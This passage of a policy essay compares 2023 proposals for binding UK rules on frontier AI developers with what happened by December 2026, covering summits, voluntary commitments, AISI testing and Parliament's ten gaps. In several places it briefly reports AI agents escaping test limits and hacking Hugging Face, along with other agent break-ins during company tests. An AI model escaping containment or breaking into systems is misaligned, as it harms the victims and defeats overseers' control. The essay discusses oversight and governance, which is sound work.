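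China was the hardest of them to include. In August the MP Darren Jones argued in UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* (2023) that China should attend, even though its presence would take military AI off the agenda. Sunak invited China, and its government attended, along with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent. Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Computer Weekly that China's presence meant the conversation would be "truly global".

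A host may well have to narrow the subject to bring rival governments together, but that doesn't mean it has to keep out trade unions. The government published the Declaration on the first day, while the roundtables were still under way, so diplomats must have settled most of the text beforehand. A few union officials at those roundtables could hardly have endangered it. They might have made the discussion less focused, but the organisers found room for about 50 more people than planned. Giving outside groups a formal say over the text, as the briefing suggested for later institutions, would have been a much greater risk to agreement.

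### Paris and Delhi

Later hosts admitted many more people. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, put attendance at over 1,000 for the Paris summit of February 2025 and 600,000 for the Delhi summit of February 2026. The Delhi figure is so large partly because the Indian government opened the event to the public.

In Paris, groups from outside government sat on a steering committee and in working groups. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that their influence varied and that access to the main summit was restricted. Nearly 300 academics, civil society experts and activists also attended a symposium on participatory AI at Sciences Po, a Paris university, according to Tech Policy Press' *Civil Society the Necessary Counterpower in AI Governance*.

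The Indian organisers went further and put civil society sessions on the main programme, but they kept civil society out on the day that Narendra Modi, the prime minister, spoke to heads of state and company executives. Hickok and colleagues, who had organised a large side event in Delhi, describe a "participation paradox" in which civil society groups get more invitations to speak but still have little say over agendas or decisions. Okolo, who had signed the 2023 communique, and Alanoca made much the same criticism.

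More than 90 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Delhi declaration, so a large public event need not prevent agreement. But Delhi was a weak test of the trade-off, because the commitments were voluntary and most attendees had no influence over them.

Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Its organisers want to hear more from people and companies in the Global South, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*. In April 2026 Connected by Data and its partners met in Geneva to discuss how to link citizens' deliberations to international AI governance, an idea Tim Davies (2026) sets out in *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance*. Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities, and Alanoca and Okolo warn that many of the people it is most important to hear from will need help with visas and travel costs.

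## Turning company promises into legal duties

Davies and Birtwistle expected the summit to end with promises. They warned that history is "littered with examples" of ambitious international agreements that achieved little because they were poorly implemented, so their fourth recommendation was a way to turn these promises into law.

The route begins with the companies that build AI, because many harms are easiest to deal with while a model is still in development. Governments find that stage hard to influence. The leading developers work in a few countries and often keep the details of their models and methods to themselves. Davies and Birtwistle therefore wanted the summit to give priority to making these companies more accountable and their systems more transparent. They proposed three steps:

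1. Developers agree to some of the measures voluntarily, which can happen quickly.
2. Governments swiftly make the measures mandatory, perhaps through contracts with the developers.
3. Formal legal requirements follow, with strong penalties for companies that do not comply.

The steps differ mainly in what happens to a company that breaks a promise. If the promise is voluntary, the company risks bad publicity. Under a contract, a government can sue or take its business elsewhere, but only against a company that signed, and only over terms the company accepted. A law also covers companies that never agreed to anything. Contracts are attractive because ministers can sign them without waiting for Parliament to pass a law. But a company needs a reason to sign, and Davies and Birtwistle do not suggest what the government might offer.

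Companies had already made some promises. In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research, and in July seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Davies and Birtwistle welcomed such commitments as something to build on.

### What companies promised at Bletchley Park

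The summit added to the promises in three ways, none of which put a legal duty on a company.

The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to possible good practice published five days before the summit, says the government had "encouraged" frontier developers to publish their safety policies. Several did, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Each company wrote its own policy and could rewrite it later, but publication let outsiders compare what a company did with what it had said it would do.

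On the summit's second day, a smaller group agreed a statement on testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the group's members as ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration the day before but was not part of this group.

The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models against risks to national security, safety and society. They acknowledged that new models need rigorous assessment before and after release. Developers accepted responsibility for safety testing, and governments accepted an increasing role in making sure outsiders tested models too. But the companies did not promise to hand over any specific model by a set date, and the statement sets no penalty for refusing.

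The statement also left Britain in a weak position. It made each government responsible for outside tests of models "developed within their countries", and most frontier models came from the United States. Governments would share results with countries where companies released the models, but only when they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Britain kept the right to protect its citizens but could not insist on seeing an American model before its release.

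Britain's own contribution was the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which grew out of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce. Davies and Birtwistle had praised the investment in the Taskforce because so much of the leading research was closed to outsiders. AISI's first milestone was to have a testing process ready for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024. The launch committed the government to spend money and hire experts, but it didn't require companies to take part in the testing.

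### Seoul and the question of access

AISI's early experience showed how much it depended on companies' goodwill. Politico reported in April 2024 that the institute had not been able to test most of the leading companies' newest models before release. But late that year, AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results.

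The companies' promises also became more specific. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as well as the United States. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its threshold.

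This promise was much stronger than the one at Bletchley Park, because it named a circumstance in which a company would have to stop. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them. In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without promptly publishing full details of the safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments. No regulator could settle the dispute or fine Google if it had broken the commitments.

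The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these are not legally binding, so Britain did not strictly reach the contract stage either.

By late 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical specialists and an international reputation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, called its work "invaluable". The report also pointed out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The lack of guaranteed action matters most, because a company that lets AISI test a model can still release it if AISI finds something alarming.

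### The law that Labour promised

For a while, Britain seemed likely to do broadly what the briefing recommended. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, still in opposition, told the BBC that a Labour government would replace voluntary testing arrangements with a statutory code requiring companies to share their test data. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reported that the Commons science committee wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if it found gaps in regulators' powers. Labour's manifesto went further and promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models.

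Labour won the election in July 2024, and the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, repeated the promise more vaguely. In November Kyle said a law making the voluntary testing agreements binding would come in 2025. Ministers postponed the bill beyond 2025, and by the summer of that year they were talking about a broader one that would also deal with copyright.

The subject returned in 2026 because OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 4 September, the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what reporting requirements applied to such incidents (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

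The same letter raised a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, Sunak's former summit representative, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah was concerned about ARIA's independence. The case also illustrates that cooperation without legal rules relies heavily on personal relationships, and that people who represent the government can later work for AI companies.

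Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) addressed the kind of AI that had interested Davies and Birtwistle more than frontier AI had. The committee, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, had heard about software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause and software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities. It found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. The Ada Lovelace Institute had made a similar point in July 2023 with three imagined cases, whereas the committee had testimony about real ones.

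The committee also wanted to stop the large companies that develop AI systems from passing liability on to the organisations that deploy them. It thought developers had far too much freedom to do this, even though deployers often have less power and are worse placed to spot risks. This supports the briefing's decision to start with developers, though Davies and Birtwistle had chosen to do so in order to address harms early.

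Ministers would not say whether they planned a law. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026) reported in openDemocracy's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

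In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given on 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Narayan argued that expertise matters as well as law, comparing the moment to 1833, when Britain created its factory inspectorate. Earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and the first four inspectors changed that. But those inspectors had laws to enforce, while AISI, which has many more than four experts, has no statute on frontier AI for them to apply.

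In a statement to Parliament the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the minister conceded that Britain could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. The measures that followed were mostly defensive. The government would use frontier AI to protect its own computer systems, set up a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, and consider changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament.

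One of those changes could be important. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical article for the website UnHerd, the government proposed a clause in mid-October that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This differs from the compulsory testing Kyle had promised, because ministers could demand access when they were worried, whereas a duty to test would apply to every powerful model before release. Even so, the clause would be the closest measure to the briefing's third step that a British government had put before Parliament.

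### Ten gaps

The business committee opened its inquiry in October by questioning former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond. On 18 November the committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which states that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI and lists ten gaps. The table compares these gaps with what the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for in 2023, in the September briefing or in *Regulating AI in the UK*.

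| Gap the committee found | Nearest request from the institute in 2023 | UK position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | A broad definition of AI safety, but no thresholds | No law |
| Legal power to get access to models | Mandatory transparency, including access to training data and audit results | No law; the October clause might provide it |
| Independent checks on companies' safety claims | Greater accountability for developers | No law |
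| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Notice of large training runs | No law |
| Evidence of safety before release | Testing before release | No law |
| Compulsory reporting of incidents | None specifically | No general duty on AI developers |
| Power to restrict or halt a model | Strong penalties, but no power to halt | No law |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | None | No law |
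| Liability and redress | Clearer rules on liability and a pilot AI ombudsman | Existing general laws, with gaps |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None specifically | Insufficient, in the committee's view |

After three years, the briefing's central demands on developers were still unmet. No British law required developers to open their models to outside scrutiny or test them before release, so there were no such duties for strong penalties to enforce. Parliament had acted against some harmful uses of AI, and Narayan could point to a ban on using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent, which addressed one of the briefing's examples. That ban covers misuse but does not regulate how frontier models are designed.

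The table also shows where the 2023 advice had become dated. The institute had focused mostly on models about to be released to the public, but the 2026 break-ins happened during companies' own tests. A law that applied only at release would not have prevented them, so the committee wants enforceable rules on containment and on how companies use their models internally.

The two sets of proposals may even conflict over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which a developer cannot recall after release. The committee was worried about these models, but Davies and Birtwistle had wanted governments to consider widening access to models to weaken the dominant companies. Open release is one of the main ways to widen access, so a government would have to decide how much extra danger to accept in exchange for more competition.

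The committee did not think one statute could fill every gap, so it proposed a combination of targeted laws, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also argued that regulation would help the economy. On its reading of OECD estimates, AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but only if people trust it enough to use it. The link between trust and adoption is plausible, but the £38 billion figure doesn't show how much regulation would add.

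### The Manchester Compact

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, responded to some of these concerns on 30 November, but by proposing an international agreement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four principles for it:

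- People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third are close to what Davies and Birtwistle wanted. Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might even work inside the companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

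Burnham said the proposal came from conversations with AI companies and other leaders, and from AISI, which had sent a letter the day before. The institute's experts wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI's abilities might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they stressed their uncertainty. Byrne asked whether the companies would go along with the four principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence. Burnham replied that people in the industry had themselves said governments needed to intervene.

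For the time being, Burnham only asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help. The government's summary of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that day did not mention a power to inspect AI developers. It did include a duty to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, as part of tougher rules for essential services, data centres and managed IT providers. Under such a rule, a hospital's supplier would have to report a break-in by an AI agent, but it is much less clear that the company that built the agent would have to report it.

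### The case for waiting

A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a domestic law on frontier AI. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quoted him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he also opposed a legal duty to have independent experts test frontier models before release, and feared that Britain could lose access to the models if it passed such a law.

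Reynolds's warning covers two losses. A company might keep a new model off the British market, which would hurt British businesses and researchers. Or it might stop showing models to AISI early, which also worries officials, according to The Guardian. The second would be worse for safety. If an American company released a dangerous model everywhere except Britain, criminals could still use it to attack British hospitals, and without early access AISI would know less about how to defend them.

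Voluntary cooperation has also let AISI test models with their safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot do and a reluctant company might not allow. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models tested this way had broken into its most difficult simulated company network. A law can compel a company to hand over a model, but it is harder to make its engineers help.

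This is a serious argument for drafting a law carefully, but a weaker one for having no law. If Smith's account is right, the government had proposed powers over foreign companies only weeks earlier, so ministers cannot have thought that every legal step would drive companies away. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and companies that give AISI access also gain from its expertise. If they would withdraw that access as soon as Parliament made it compulsory, the present arrangement is less secure than its defenders suggest. Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

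The European Union has tried this, although most of the leading developers are based outside the EU too. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. These rules correspond to at least four of the business committee's ten gaps: access to models, evidence of safety, incident reporting and the power to stop a release.

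The comparison is imperfect, because the EU has more than six times Britain's population and companies have much more to lose by leaving its market. Britain could give companies less reason to leave by copying the EU's duties, since those that already carry out an evaluation for Brussels could send the same one to London at little extra cost. They might still stop showing AISI their models early.

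The EU had not shown by early December that its powers worked either. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the agent break-ins, perhaps that month. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts such tests outside the Act. If they are right, the EU has the same gap as Britain at the testing stage, when the 2026 incidents took place.
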